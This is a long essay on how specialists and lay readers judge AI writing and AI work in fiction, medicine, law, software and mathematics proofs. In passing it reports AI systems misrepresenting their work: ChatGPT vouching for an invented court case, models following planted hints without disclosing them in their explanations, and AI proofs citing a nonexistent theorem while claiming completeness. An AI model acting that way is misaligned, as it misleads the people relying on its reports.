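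Other explanations look more like discernment. Two trained readers faulted the same imitation of Annie Ernaux for explaining too much, because the narrator says twice that she felt out of place in an expensive restaurant. In the version they preferred, the narrator watches another girl eat yogurt and admits that she hadn't known what yogurt was. Anyone can check that criticism against the text, and a reader who had missed the repetition might well agree once somebody pointed it out.

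Longer explanations don't prove that MFA students notice more, though. They spend years in workshops learning to justify their reactions, and a general reader could feel that a passage was overexplained without knowing how to say so.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for a similar split in five older datasets, which contained 1,471 stories and synopses judged by 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and how much the mood varied. For each reader, they trained a small program to predict which of two texts that reader would score higher, and recorded which features the program relied on. They then used a computer to sort the readers into two groups by these profiles, without using information about who was an expert.

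Sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading mattered more to one group, made up mostly of general readers. Critics and professional writers were mostly in the other group, to whom themes, rhythm, rhetorical variety and shifts of feeling mattered more. Literature students were in both groups. Marco and colleagues conclude that a universal standard of "good writing" may be an oversimplification.

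That would follow if the groups differed only in taste. But the same profiles would appear if the experts noticed more, because a reader who can't hear the rhythm of a sentence will give it no weight.

The readers also judged different texts. In one dataset, business students compared synopses by ordinary writers with those of a small language model, and preferred the model's about 58% of the time. In another, experts compared stories from *The New Yorker* with the output of models such as GPT-3.5, and preferred the models' output about 2% of the time. Much of that gap may be due to the choice of *New Yorker* stories, so the difference between the two reader profiles may partly reflect what each group read. The imitation experiment avoids this problem because both groups judged the same pairs.

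### Does agreement make the trained readers right?

A natural argument for trusting the trained readers is that they tended to agree with one another about which passages were better, while the general readers hardly did. If some passages really are better, people who can see quality should tend to pick the same ones. By this reasoning, the trained readers were seeing something real, and the general readers were mostly responding to whatever happened to please them that day.

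Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, supports the factual part. The last column uses kappa and the group's overall lean to show roughly how often two readers from the same group would agree about quality.

| Judging quality | Kappa | Pairs on which two readers agree |
|---|---|---|
| Trained readers, prompting alone | 0.41 | 77 in 100 |
| Trained readers, fine-tuned | 0.67 | 84 in 100 |
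| General readers, prompting alone | 0.08 | 55 in 100 |
| General readers, fine-tuned | 0.12 | 63 in 100 |

The trained readers agreed too often for their choices to have been arbitrary. They were responding to the same features of the text. It is harder to establish whether those features amount to quality, because people who learned the same rules will agree whether or not the rules are good. For example, two wine judges from the same school might both mark down a cloudy wine that another tradition prizes.

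The writers raised this possibility. One told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that an MFA pushes people to write in a very specific way and many students arrive having read the same books. Another saw little difference between the sameness of AI prose and the sameness that American writing programmes encourage. These 28 writers also wrote the human passages, so those who liked what their programmes had taught them would tend to like one another's work.

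Low agreement also doesn't show that general readers can't judge. If one reader prefers plain prose and another prefers ornate prose, both may choose carefully and still disagree. Showing them the same pairs a month later would help separate firm tastes from guesses, because a reader with a firm taste should mostly make the same choices again.

The trained readers agreed with one another more in the fine-tuned pairs, where they preferred the AI passages, than in the prompted pairs. If their agreement is evidence that the human passages were better in the prompted pairs, it is at least as strong evidence that the AI passages were often better in the fine-tuned ones.

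On balance, the trained readers' verdict deserves much more weight as a judgment of craft than as a prediction of what the public will enjoy. They pointed to faults that others can check, such as the repetition in the restaurant scene. They also did not know who had written each passage, so it is hard to dismiss them as professionals defending their trade. To find out how much of their verdict comes from shared training, researchers would need expert readers from outside American writing programmes to judge the same passages.

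### What fine-tuning removed

The trained readers might also have agreed about the prompted passages because they all recognized them as machine-written. Chakrabarty and colleagues checked this with Pangram, a program that scores how likely a text is to be machine-written. It flagged 97% of the prompted AI passages, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. In the prompted pairs, trained readers were much less likely to choose a passage with a high score, but general readers were not.

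This evidence is weaker than it sounds because nearly every prompted AI passage had a high score and no human passage did, so the score almost perfectly separated AI writing from human writing. When trained readers judged quality, the odds ratio for a high score was 0.13, the same as for their overall preference for human writing. The result therefore can't show whether they disliked the AI's style or some other weakness in the same passages.

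Before fine-tuning, the density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's score and the trained readers' choices. After fine-tuning, it accounted for 1.3%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Clichés were therefore part of what trained readers disliked, but together with two other features of style they explained only about a quarter of the link found before fine-tuning.

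Switching models does not explain the reversal. Trained readers had preferred GPT-4o's passages in only 12% of pairs when it was prompted with instructions, below the average for the three models, even though general readers liked its passages best. Fine-tuning raised the trained readers' figure about fivefold.

The reversal shows that the trained readers had partly relied on marks of AI style that fine-tuning can remove. That was reasonable, since a cliché weakens a story whoever wrote it. But some of them may have learned to treat those marks as a sign that the rest of the story was poor too, which doesn't work once the marks are gone. Fine-tuning may also have improved the prose in other ways. A cleaner test would be to edit the clichés out of the prompted passages, change nothing else, and ask the same readers again.

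Ordinary readers also confuse authorship with quality. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) studied 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books. Some reviewers had concrete evidence of AI authorship, such as an author who did not seem to exist. Others wrote "AI-generated" mainly to say that a book was shallow or generic.

### Detecting a machine

Detection is easier to study than quality because it has ground truth. Somebody knows who wrote the text.

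General readers are bad at telling AI writing from human writing. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) describes a study by Porter and Machery in which readers without expertise in poetry judged poems by GPT-3.5 to be human work more often than poems by canonical poets. Their accuracy was 46.6%, according to Dibia, slightly below chance, and they rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. They may have expected a machine to write clumsily and mistaken difficult poems for clumsy ones.

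Specialists often do little better. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 that covered text, images and voices. Seventeen medical-school admissions readers correctly identified the authorship of personal statements 56% of the time, and 20 oral surgeons were right 54% of the time about full-length research manuscripts. Forty-five psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell an AI's mental-health advice from an expert's. These results are not very surprising, because training in a field such as surgery does not teach people what a language model's prose is like.

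There were exceptions. Two people who rated applications to a physical therapy programme identified the AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. Two poetry critics both identified a machine's poem, though two people might have done the same by guessing. Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of judges, ignoring how many texts each had read. By that method, even the two near-perfect raters don't count as reliably better than chance, so the review may somewhat understate how well people can identify AI-written text.

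People who often use language models can be far better at recognizing machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired readers to sort 300 non-fiction articles into human and machine-written. Five frequent users with no special training voted on each article, and their vote was wrong on only one of the 300. They did well even when the machine's text had been paraphrased or "humanized" to disguise it. They relied heavily on particular words, but also noticed broader patterns that are hard for software to assess.

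That skill may not carry over to other kinds of text. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers who often used AI were no better than others at telling which translation a machine had made. A translator has to follow somebody else's sentences, which may leave less room for the words a model tends to overuse. The fine-tuned imitations copy an author's habits, so they are probably hard to detect for the same reason, but the readers in Russell and her colleagues' study did not see them.

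Frequent use might help partly because it gives people feedback. Someone who asks a chatbot for an article knows that a chatbot wrote it. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested feedback directly with 254 Czech speakers. Each participant saw pairs of short texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and said which was human and how sure they were. Some participants learned after every pair whether they had been right, and the rest found out only at the end.

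Participants started with mistaken ideas about how stiff or readable AI text would be. Those who got immediate feedback became more accurate, and their confidence became a better guide to when they were right. Without feedback, participants made the most errors when they felt most confident. Even a novelist who reads well is in much the same position if she never learns which passages a machine wrote.

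### Writers who had picked the machine

A few weeks after the imitation experiment, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the 28 writers and told them what they had chosen. Several were shaken. One was horrified because she had thought she could recognize AI writing. Another, who had been pleased with her imitation of Roxane Gay, began to doubt her grasp of language. A third realized she had been looking mainly for readability and might have chosen the easier passage over the more original one. The general readers explained their choices in a similar way.

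Some responded that writing was valuable for other reasons. One man said that he wrote to think, and that AI removed the part of the process that mattered to him. If that is why writing matters, a blind test of finished passages can't measure its value. But many of the writers had started with a different claim, that they would know good human prose when they saw it.

The interviews probably make the writers' results look worse than they were. Before each interview, the researchers sent the writer 15 pairs of passages. In ten, another reader had preferred an AI passage to the writer's own, and in the other five, the writer had preferred an AI passage to a colleague's. For the prompted passages, a representative sample would have consisted mostly of pairs in which the trained readers chose the human's work.

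The writers also seem to have treated their failure to detect AI writing as a failure to judge quality, though the question they had answered was which passage was better written. A trained reader who praised the run of short, repeated clauses in an imitation of Marilynne Robinson had described a real feature of the text, and learning that GPT-4o produced it doesn't make the rhythm worse. The writers did have good reason to stop believing that their ear for prose also let them identify who had written a passage.

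### Newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the imitation experiment with models from 2026, which would show whether the gap between trained and general readers persists without fine-tuning. Current models might avoid the clichés that made GPT-4o's writing recognizable, or their writing might have new features that trained readers dislike just as much.

The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of test, such as a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026 that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite. More than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI's. That is close to the 57% of general readers in the prompted condition of Chakrabarty and colleagues' own study. However, the quiz's readers chose to take part, and without a trained group for comparison, their answers provide no evidence about expertise.

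*Frontier models need only one text* (November 2026) reports that leading models can identify an author, human or AI, from a single text. This suggests that AI writing still has a recognizable style, at least to other AI systems.

Readers in the June 2026 translation study favoured human work more than those in the quiz did. Most were pleasantly surprised by the AI translations, including some who had edited poor ones before, but they generally preferred the human versions. One participant correctly identified the AI translation and still preferred it. The consensus was that the AI system could produce a first draft for an expert translator to edit, but that its work was not ready to publish unedited.

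## Hidden failures: errors that only a specialist notices

In medicine, law and software, unlike in fiction, evidence outside the text can often show whether an objection is correct. These fields are therefore better for testing whether specialists notice real errors that other people miss.

The chatbot's omission of the drug interaction was a hidden failure, because it mattered and a careful lay assessor would miss it. Many serious errors aren't hidden. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot advising someone in Britain to ring Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number. That mistake could be fatal, but most people in Britain would notice it.

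Hidden failures can be common. A chatbot might leave out the same drug interaction every time and hardly any patient would notice, whereas nearly everyone who saw it give the wrong emergency number would notice, even if that happened only once in 10,000 conversations. A specialist's objection is a matter of taste, however, if the work would serve its purpose equally well either way, as when a doctor would have put the dose in the first line instead of the third.

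A layperson can discover a hidden failure. The patient's son could have found the interaction by looking up the two drugs together, but nothing in the answer gave him a reason to check.

### What a reader would need to know

Some hidden failures take only one fact to spot. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 70 questions that doctors and medical students had sent to a German hospital's drug advice service. One answer described Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller. A reader who doesn't recognize the name has no reason to question that description.

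Other errors break a convention of the field. The maintainers of a software project, who decide which changes to accept, usually expect new code to come with tests that will catch later breakage. In 2025 METR reviewed code by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that lacked adequate tests but did what the task asked, so a customer who ran the program would see it work.

Some errors are omissions, which a reader can catch only by knowing what is missing. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, had Llama-3.1-70B analyse why a television company's sales peaked on certain dates. The analysis left out holidays. Most of the marketing and sales professionals who read it missed this, although they know that holidays affect sales.

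Other errors are noticeable only to a reader who knows what tends to happen later. Two people in Bean and colleagues' experiment described nearly the same symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would reject the second answer because she knows how quickly such a patient can get worse. It sounds sensible to a layperson because it is familiar advice for a migraine.

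These kinds overlap, but they differ in how easily a lay reader can check for them. Anyone can look up Actrapid in a minute, but missing material is harder to notice because there is no word on the page to look up. Virk and Liu's participants flagged explicit mistakes more often than omissions. When the AI was supposed to add new variables that would help predict sales, none of the ten people in the first survey named one it should have included.

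### The argument from surface quality

A common worry is that lay people may trust AI's work more than it deserves. The argument is that they rely on surface quality because they can't judge much else, and that surface quality can improve without the work becoming more correct. This can happen, for instance, if developers train a model on the approval of people who can't see its errors.

The argument shows only that misplaced confidence is possible. How common it is depends on how often the work is wrong and whether people check it. Researchers can test both premises. If lay readers rely on surface quality, their ratings should hardly fall when a well-written answer is wrong. If surface quality can vary independently of correctness, some well-written answers should be wrong, and polishing a wrong answer's prose shouldn't make it right.

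### Medicine

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested the first premise directly. The researchers took 150 questions that patients had put to doctors on a health website and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged the accuracy of GPT-3's answers, which the researchers then sorted into a high-accuracy group (56%) and a low-accuracy group (44%). Lay people rated a selection of answers without knowing who had written them. The table shows the averages for 96 participants, on a scale of 1 to 5 except in the first row.

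| Lay rating | Doctors' answers | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Understood the answer | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Lay people rated the low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. One pair of answers shows how this could happen. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung and described the treatment. GPT-3 said surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to, which sounds balanced and careful. Some of the doctors' answers also looked careless, and one about taping fingers was full of typing errors.

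The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Lay people rated the low-accuracy answers slightly below the high-accuracy ones in every row, so they may have had some sense of which were worse. The accuracy labels are also open to doubt, because the physicians who assigned them knew that an AI had written the answers. Six other physicians, who didn't know the source, rated GPT-3's answers about as accurate as the doctors' overall. Different physicians rated the answers in each condition, so knowing the source may not explain the whole difference. But some answers labeled low-accuracy might have passed a blind review.

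Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of everyday medical situations and asked what kind of care each situation required and which conditions might be responsible. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The others used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

When given the full descriptions, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher among people who didn't use the models. The two groups were about equally good at choosing the right kind of care.

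Much of this gap is unrelated to hidden errors in the output. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, partly because people had left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. A doctor would have asked for the rest, but a patient who doesn't know which symptoms matter can't tell that the chatbot should have done the same.

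The rest of the gap better fits the argument about surface quality. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. The participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so the participants' own judgment added very little. The wrong suggestions were written as fluently as the right ones, so people had little to help them tell the two apart.

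*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against the first premise. The researchers showed 115 people 15 short chatbot conversations about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. Participants trusted the inaccurate advice about two points less than the accurate advice on a seven-point scale, and the chatbot's confident or tentative tone made little difference. Lay people can evidently notice some bad medical advice however it is phrased.

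Between 11% and 36% of participants agreed that a given piece of inaccurate advice was accurate, and the highest figure was for advice about a headache with disturbed vision. Three in ten also disagreed with one of the accurate answers about a feverish child.

The errors may have been unusually easy to catch, because the researchers had asked an AI tool to write inaccurate answers on purpose. The researchers also decided which answers were accurate without a clinician's review. If the errors were mostly obvious, people may still miss hidden ones despite this result.

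*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models: ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five physicians and ten lay people rated the models' answers to 30 questions that people had posted online. The physicians' ratings distinguished between the models, but the lay ratings hardly did. However, the physicians rated accuracy, completeness and possible harm, while the lay people rated clarity, usability and trustworthiness. Answers can be equally clear but differ in accuracy, so part of the contrast may come from what each group was asked to rate.

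Afolabi and colleagues' other experiments are better evidence for the second premise. They gave the models medical exam questions and added a line claiming that a wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. Someone who saw only the explanation would usually have read a medical argument for a wrong answer, with no sign of why the model had chosen it. The hints were artificial, but patients often say what they think is wrong with them, which could influence a model in a similar way.

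### Do better models solve the problem?

Models have become much more accurate since GPT-3. Without misleading hints, the three models in Afolabi and colleagues' study answered 86% to 92% of the exam questions correctly. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026), a review, reports that clinicians generally found no major harmful errors in AI answers, though they found occasional inaccuracies.

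The argument against trusting answers one can't check weakens as the source becomes more accurate, because it is reasonable to trust a source that is nearly always right. If a patient believes everything a chatbot tells her and it is right 98% of the time, she will be wrong 2% of the time, and she might do worse by relying on her own judgment. But she would also have less reason to check its answers. When four answers in ten are poor, anyone who checks a few will soon learn to be careful, but when only 2% are wrong, most batches of 30 will contain no errors to find.

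Accuracy on exam questions doesn't guarantee good advice in an emergency. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues of ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions. In more than half of the true emergencies, it advised getting medical care within a day or two instead of going to an emergency department. Few patients could tell from the answer that this was too slow.

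The size of this problem is disputed. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) retests such failures with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and other models. It compares an exam-style format with messages written the way patients write, and argues that the format accounts for part of the measured failure. If so, the chatbot's real users may be getting better or worse advice than the tests suggest.

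### Law

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 288 lay people read legal advice from lawyers and from ChatGPT. Participants were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice when they didn't know the source, and about equally willing to act on either when they did. In the third experiment, they could tell the two apart somewhat better than chance. The lawyers wrote longer advice in simpler language, so ChatGPT's more complex wording may have sounded more expert.

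These experiments measured people's willingness to act on advice, not whether the advice was sound, so they don't show that anyone's confidence was misplaced. Preferring ChatGPT's answers would have been sensible if they were as good as the lawyers' and easier to use. To test whether surface quality misleads people about legal advice, researchers would have to know which advice was wrong.

Court records identify wrong answers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a claim against an airline, a New York lawyer filed a brief in 2023 that relied on six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers couldn't find them. The lawyer who filed the brief had tried to check one by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was in the standard legal databases. The judge wrote that this decision had flaws of style and reasoning that real appeal court decisions don't generally have,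 and he called its legal analysis gibberish. He fined the lawyer, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

The lawyer had practised for about 30 years, so he wasn't an ordinary lay assessor. But he had worked mostly in state courts, and the case depended on federal and international aviation law. The judge could tell from the text that something was wrong. The airline's lawyers only had to search for the case names, which a lay person could also have done.

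In a 2025 case at the High Court in London, a man suing a bank had done legal research himself, partly with publicly available AI tools, and his solicitor put the results before the court without checking them. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 did not exist. Many of the others were real but did not contain the words quoted from them or did not support the point at issue. A search is enough to find an invented case, but noticing that a real case doesn't support the argument requires reading it and understanding what the court decided.

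The same problem affects tools made for lawyers. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested AI research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which draw on databases of real cases. Between 17% and 33% of the answers contained false statements or cited sources that did not support them. A link to a real case makes an answer look more reliable, so a reader who only confirms that the case exists will be reassured without knowing whether it supports the answer.

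By the end of 2025, legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database listed several hundred court decisions involving invented material, much of it submitted by people without a lawyer. The database can't show how common the problem is, because it covers only errors that somebody caught and a court wrote about. Invented cases are probably overrepresented, since they are the easiest errors to prove.

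### Most people say they check

Errors that people can't see by reading matter less if they check what AI tells them. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). Seventy per cent thought AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they check its output at least some of the time, and 13% said they always do.

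This is good evidence that the public doesn't believe everything a chatbot writes, but weaker evidence that it catches hidden failures. People may overstate how often they check, and the New York lawyer would truthfully have said that he had checked. About a quarter of respondents said they compare the output with other sources. Doing so should expose an invented case or an insulin misidentified as a painkiller, but is less likely to reveal an omission they didn't think to look for.

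Another 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious, seems absurd or contradicts what they already know. By definition, a hidden failure doesn't look suspicious to them. Kelley and colleagues acknowledge that this habit may lead people to skip checking when the only errors are hard to spot.

### Software

Virk and Liu tested how well people find errors when they are looking for them. They recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional experience of programming or data science. Llama-3.1-70B wrote code for eight analyses of sales data, then explained its methods and results in plain English. Participants saw only the explanations, which the researchers had corrected where necessary to match the code.

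The researchers warned participants on every task that the AI often made mistakes, asked them to list its shortcomings and offered a bonus to the three who did best. Participants still missed many serious flaws, and no flaw was found by everyone. In one task, the AI was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000, which five of the ten participants noticed.

Readers can see that flaw without training in statistics, which is a problem for the idea of hidden failures. Virk and Liu report that 40.7% of the recorded flaws took no technical or marketing knowledge to identify. (They give the total as 79 flaws, but their percentages fit a total of 54.) If so, lay people may be able to catch many of the errors they miss just by reading more carefully.

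Virk and Liu describe the figure as a share of the flaws that participants identified, so it should be read with care. People are more likely to identify flaws they have the knowledge to see, so the share among the flaws they missed could be lower. But the reply is correct about some important cases. All ten failed to object when the AI, asked to maximize sales, considered only levels of spending that the company had tried before, although a business can obviously spend more than it ever has.

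Better presentation helped readers notice the simplest flaws. In a second survey, the researchers divided the explanations into steps, and eight of nine readers noticed the untested prices. When the researchers also listed alternative methods beside each step, only four of nine did, perhaps because the technical details distracted them. These groups are very small, but if layout alone can reveal an error, readers missed it because of how the AI presented its work, not because they lacked a specialist's knowledge.

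Participants also raised invalid objections. One wanted the AI to use more data for testing its predictions than for training, the reverse of normal practice. A study that counted every objection as a detected error would have credited him with finding one.

In professional programming, automated tests do some of the checking by running the code and comparing the result with the expected one, so polished prose can't influence them. But they check only what programmers thought to include. METR (2025), in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR judged none of the passing code ready to accept without changes. Common problems included missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code. The code still had some value, since fixing these problems would have taken a programmer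 a little under half an hour per task on average.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reported a larger comparison. Four maintainers reviewed 296 code changes to three software projects, all written by AI systems released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR estimated that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests. Some rejected changes failed to solve the problem or broke other code, and others fell short on code quality.

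METR also mixed in 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted in the past, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. A rejection of an AI's work therefore did not necessarily mean that the work was defective. The estimate of one half already allows for this strictness. The AI systems also had no chance to respond to criticism, as a human programmer normally would, and they could probably have fixed some of the problems easily.

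### More errors, or more objections?

A specialist who flags more problems than a lay person may be noticing more errors, or may just be quicker to object. Suppose a researcher takes 100 answers known to be correct and plants a serious error in 20 of them. A lay reader flags ten answers, including two with planted errors. A specialist flags 50, including ten with planted errors. The specialist has found five times as many errors, but both readers did only as well as someone flagging the same number of answers at random. If the specialist had flagged 20 answers and 16 of them contained planted errors, she would have done far better than chance, which would catch about four.

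Krichevsky and colleagues' study shows how hard it is to spot errors without this kind of test. Three doctors with different amounts of experience compared ChatGPT 3.5's 70 answers with the advice service's answers and noted which contained false information.

| Doctor's experience | ChatGPT answers flagged | Advice service's answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 32 of 70 | 4 of 70 |
| 4 years | 23 of 70 | 5 of 70 |
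| 23 years, specialist in clinical pharmacology | 39 of 70 | 12 of 70 |

The specialist flagged the most in both columns. This could be because expertise reveals hidden failures or because the specialist was a stricter reader. The doctor with one year of experience flagged more of ChatGPT's answers than the doctor with four, and the three agreed poorly about which answers contained errors. The doctors' comments suggest that they sometimes counted an omission as false information. They could almost always tell which answer came from ChatGPT, so they may have looked harder for mistakes in it.

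Some of the errors were certainly real. Two other investigators picked out the most serious ones, including the description of Actrapid as a painkiller, and anyone can confirm those in a reference book. The study would be more informative if someone had checked every flag in the same way.

Tests with planted or confirmed errors also show what specialists miss. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (2026) gave three radiologists 300 reports containing 335 errors that experts had confirmed. The radiologists identified 67%, 53% and 45% of the errors, while the model Qwen3 identified 96%. Every report contained an error, so the comparison can't show how often the radiologists or the model would wrongly flag a sound report.

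*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) also used known errors. Forty-six physicians made 736 decisions about skin problems with a model's help, without being told that some of its answers or citations were wrong. The model made them more accurate overall but also led them to rely on it when they shouldn't have. Because the study included only physicians, it can't show whether lay people would have missed more errors.

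Most research on AI in health care doesn't count errors this way. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people judged a model's answers. The panels generally had five members or fewer, and they commonly used five-point scales or criteria that each study's researchers had devised.

A convincing test would give specialists and lay people the same outputs, some sound and some with known errors, without revealing which came from AI. It would offer both groups the same time and reward, count false alarms as well as errors found, and include errors that only show up later. Specialists would have to find more of the errors without raising proportionally more false alarms. None of the medical, legal or software studies described here did all of this.

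## Mathematics: when even specialists struggle to check

Mathematics seems well suited to the kind of test that medicine, law and software lacked. A proof is a chain of steps, each of which has to follow from earlier steps or established results. If every step follows, the theorem is true, even if the proof is badly written, but a single invalid step makes the whole proof fail.

Someone has to check the steps of a research proof, but few people can. A geometer reading a paper on probability is nearly a lay assessor, much like the astrophysicists who did poorly in Collins's game. Even specialists in the right field can take years to review a long technical paper, as the mathematician Melissa Lee points out in Information Age (2026).

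People who praise or dismiss a proof may be judging whether it is correct, whether it is new, or whether it teaches them anything. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Mathematicians accepted it for 11 years, until Percy Heawood found an error in it. Kempe's idea was still new and useful, and Heawood used it to prove that five colours are enough. The first correct proof for four colours, in 1976, relied on a computer to check more than a thousand cases, and many mathematicians complained that it didn't help them see why the theorem is true.

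### Ten unpublished problems

In February 2026 a group of mathematicians started the First Proof project to test how well AI systems can prove statements that come up in real research. They posed ten questions from their own work whose answers they had not yet published, so no system could look up the answers. The Sociable reported that public models, including GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up when experts reviewed them.

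AI companies' internal systems did far better in that round, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. But the organisers could not verify how much people had helped. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes OpenAI as acknowledging that its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful. The organisers also found some solutions nearly impossible to vet, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences.

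For the second round, in June, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026, *First Proof Second Batch*) collected ten new problems with unpublished human proofs of at most eight pages, and ran four AI systems on them themselves. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses, which are programs that call public models many times and have them check and improve the work. One harness returned no answer to one problem, which left 39 solutions.

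Thirty specialists graded the solutions, two or three per solution. They knew that an AI had written each one but not which AI. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Revisions counted as minor if the referee trusted any competent specialist to make them without a second review.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
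|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, together covering seven of the ten problems. Momus's score may be too low because technical faults corrupted some of its runs.

*Nature* headlined its report "Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test" (Castelvecchi, 2026), but the humans' perfect score was guaranteed because the organisers used only problems that people had already solved. They had also tried the problems on several AI models beforehand, and none of those models solved any of the final ten. The test shows how often the AI systems could solve a problem that some specialist had already solved, so it was not a contest between the two.

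Problems that were hard for people weren't always hard for AI. Problem 6 came out of four to five months of serious work by two mathematicians, and ChatGPT solved it for $11. Problem 4 took its author about two weeks of part-time work, and no system got close. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature but weren't clearly harder.

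### One problem solved and another failed

Problem 5 concerns something like a wire whose ends are held at zero temperature. Heat spreads along the wire while random noise disturbs every point, and any point whose temperature is exactly zero gets an infinitely sharp push upwards. The wire may eventually settle into a steady pattern of fluctuation, in which the probability of each temperature profile stops changing. The problem was to prove or disprove that there is at most one such pattern. The three mathematicians who posed it had spent four to five weeks proving that there is at most one.

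The usual methods fail because the push is so sharp. ProofCouncil first divided time into small pieces to show that the push's total effect is limited. This let it treat the push as a small disturbance of a simpler wire that has no push and a known long-run pattern. The two wires are similar enough to rule out a second pattern. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless. Abouzaid and colleagues note that it used a different approach from the human proof and established a somewhat stronger result along the way.

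ChatGPT also offered what it called a complete proof of Problem 5, and all three referees rejected it. The solution cited a published result as holding for every starting state of the wire, when it holds only for almost every starting state. In mathematics, "almost every" allows exceptions as long as their total probability is zero. If a second pattern existed, it could consist entirely of states that have zero probability under the first, so the proof needed to cover exactly these exceptions. The solution even identified this as the key point. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error. To find it, a reader would have to know both the cited result and why the word "almost" matters.

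Rejecting ChatGPT's solution to Problem 4 took less insight. The problem is about mapping one four-dimensional box onto another without enlarging the area of any surface inside it. Its author, Larry Guth, had proved that if the first box is much thinner than the second, it must be large in one of two precise ways. ChatGPT quoted a theorem practically identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth. That paper contains no such statement. One referee wrote that the solution "trivially deduces the desired theorem from the one it hallucinated."

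The other three systems failed at Problem 4 in different ways. The UCLA harness proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. Momus's first page contains two inequalities, neither of which can hold for boxes of every size, because doubling the boxes multiplies one side by 16 and the other by 32. ProofCouncil ran up $951 in fees, made some progress and clearly labeled its proof incomplete. Referees rejected that solution too, but a partial proof labeled as such takes much less work to assess than a false proof presented as complete.

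### Detail in the wrong places

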